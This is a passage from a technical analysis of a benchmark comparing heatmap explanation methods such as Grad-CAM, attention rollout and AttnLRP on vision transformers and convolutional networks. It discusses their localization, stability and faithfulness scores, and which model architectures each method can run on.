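The table shows the results for ViT-B/16. Max-sensitivity measures how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. Faithfulness correlation compares scores with the effects of removal, as in Šula's tests. Sparseness is high when a few positions hold most of the total score.

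| Measure | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Max-sensitivity (lower is more stable) | 1.94 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | −0.001 | −0.023 | −0.009 |
| Sparseness | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

The pointing game is easier than it looks because Nishankar and colleagues replace the object's outline with a rectangle around it, and these rectangles cover 59% of the image on average. A random point scored 0.61, so rollout did only slightly better than chance. If every rectangle covered exactly 59% of its image, trying three random points per image and keeping the best would score 1 − 0.41³ = 0.93, the same as Grad-CAM, so it matters a great deal on this test to fix the layer in advance.

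The energy-based version is stricter because it uses the object's exact outline, and a random map scores only 0.18. Grad-CAM scored 0.56 on ViT-B/16, the highest of the six methods tested. This supports using it to find objects, though 44% of the total fell outside the outline. Nishankar and colleagues didn't run this test on rollout or AttnLRP.

Rollout is by far the most stable method, but probably because its maps are almost flat, as its low sparseness indicates. A completely flat map would be perfectly stable and contain no information.

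Grad-CAM's stability is uncertain. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images with their own short implementation, Grad-CAM's average max-sensitivity was 0.27 instead of 1.94, which would make it more stable than AttnLRP rather than less. They attribute the difference to the software and the target layer, although they describe the same layer for both runs. Knowing the tensor and weighting may therefore not be enough to reproduce a result.

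Nishankar and colleagues compared the faithfulness correlation rankings of 11 methods across all eight models and found no consistent differences (p = 0.57). They left out rollout and AttnLRP because neither runs on every model, but those two also score close to zero on ViT-B/16.

The test's settings help explain the failure. Each image gets only 20 trials, and a correlation from 20 unrelated pairs has a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23. The measured spread between images was 0.22 to 0.25, close to what chance would produce. Each trial also changed only 224 features. If each feature is one pixel, that is less than half a percent of the image, which may be too little to affect the prediction much. The result is therefore weak evidence about which methods are faithful.

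### Why the benchmark does not isolate the tensor

Besides reading different tensors, Grad-CAM uses the last block and a class gradient, while rollout combines all 12 blocks and ignores the class. Any of these differences could have caused their 0.29 gap on the pointing game.

Grad-CAM++ reads the same embedding tensor as Grad-CAM but gives each position its own weight when it combines the gradients. On ViT-B/16, this change alone lowered the pointing-game score by 0.44, to 0.49, which is below chance. The gap was smaller on the stricter outline test, where Grad-CAM++ scored 0.44 and Grad-CAM scored 0.56.

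Nishankar and colleagues trace the problem to a fraction in the Grad-CAM++ weights. Its denominator combines second and third derivatives and can approach zero when all tokens attend to one another, which makes the weights extremely large. In the repeated stability test, the median max-sensitivity of Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, but one image reached 523. On Swin, where most attention stays within small windows, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were almost identical.

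Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every score before scaling the heatmaps, which may also have affected the ranking. This doesn't affect Rollout, which has no negative scores, or Grad-CAM, which removes them with its ReLU. But AttnLRP can produce negative scores, so a patch with a score of −0.7, which is strong evidence against the class, becomes brighter than a patch with a score of 0.5, which is evidence for it. AttnLRP might have done better on the pointing game if the test had used only its positive scores.

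The benchmark does not include GenAtt or the attention version of Grad-CAM. Adding the attention version of Grad-CAM would give two methods that share a name, gradient target and pooled weighting but read different tensors. Running both on the last block of ViT-B/16 would test the choice between attention and embeddings much more directly.

### Which models each method can run on

Classifying a method by the tensor it reads is more useful for predicting which models it can run on. The table lists Grad-CAM's results for all eight models in the benchmark and shows whether Nishankar and colleagues could run rollout on each one.

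| Model | How it mixes positions | Rollout | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, share inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | No | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Global attention | Yes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | No | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a reduced set of keys and values | No | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | No | 1.00 | 0.60 |
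| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | No | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | No | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | No | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random baseline | | | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers, so they must all be square and refer to the same tokens. The model must also have a class token. Only ViT-B/16 meets these conditions.

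Swin's early layers divide the image into windows, each with its own attention matrix, and the network merges groups of four tokens between stages. In the first stage of PVT-v2, 3,136 tokens attend to 49 combined tokens, so the attention matrix isn't square and an identity matrix can't be added to it. None of the six newer transformers has a class token.

Linear attention avoids computing the attention matrix at all. For one head, its output for token *i* is:

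oᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀ (Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ) / (φ(qᵢ) · Σⱼ φ(kⱼ))

Here φ is a simple function whose outputs are never negative, such as the ReLU. The sums over *j* are the same for every query, so standard software computes them once and doesn't produce a separate weight for each pair of tokens. A researcher could still calculate these weights for a heatmap, since token *j* contributes in proportion to φ(qᵢ) · φ(kⱼ).

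These limits apply to rollout more than to attention-map methods in general. In Swin's last stage, the image is a 7 by 7 grid of tokens. The grid fits in one window, so each head has a complete 49 by 49 attention matrix. Swin averages its final tokens, so every row of that matrix can have a gradient. Multiplying each entry by its gradient and summing each column would give one score per position without a class token. Nishankar and colleagues didn't test such a method.

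AttnLRP has a different limit, because the software has no rules specific to the other six transformers. It could still run on them with generic rules, but Nishankar and colleagues left those results out because they would no longer describe AttnLRP.

Grad-CAM needs only a grid of feature vectors and a gradient, so it runs on all eight models, but its heatmaps aren't always useful. On EfficientViT-B2, it scored below chance on the pointing game and only slightly above chance on the outline test. On the same model, SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.92 on the pointing game and Occlusion scored 0.88, so the model evidently uses the object and Grad-CAM fails to show it.

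Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention gives every position access to the whole image and spreads information too evenly. Over 20 images, the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much between positions as Swin's, with a coefficient of variation of 0.29 against 0.56. This is consistent with Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT but doesn't fully explain it, because ViT-B/16 and MaxViT also mix information across the whole image and Grad-CAM did well on both. A flat feature map should also produce a weak or diffuse heatmap, but the heatmaps for EfficientViT had sharp peaks in the wrong places.

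Grad-CAM can still get a low localization score when it reads the tensor correctly. On Swin, it splits the class score exactly among the final tokens, apart from the bias and the ReLU, yet only 51% of its heatmap lies inside the object's outline. Part of the rest falls outside because each grid cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and can extend past the object's edge. Another part may come from background tokens that carry information about the object, as in Karjauv's masking test.
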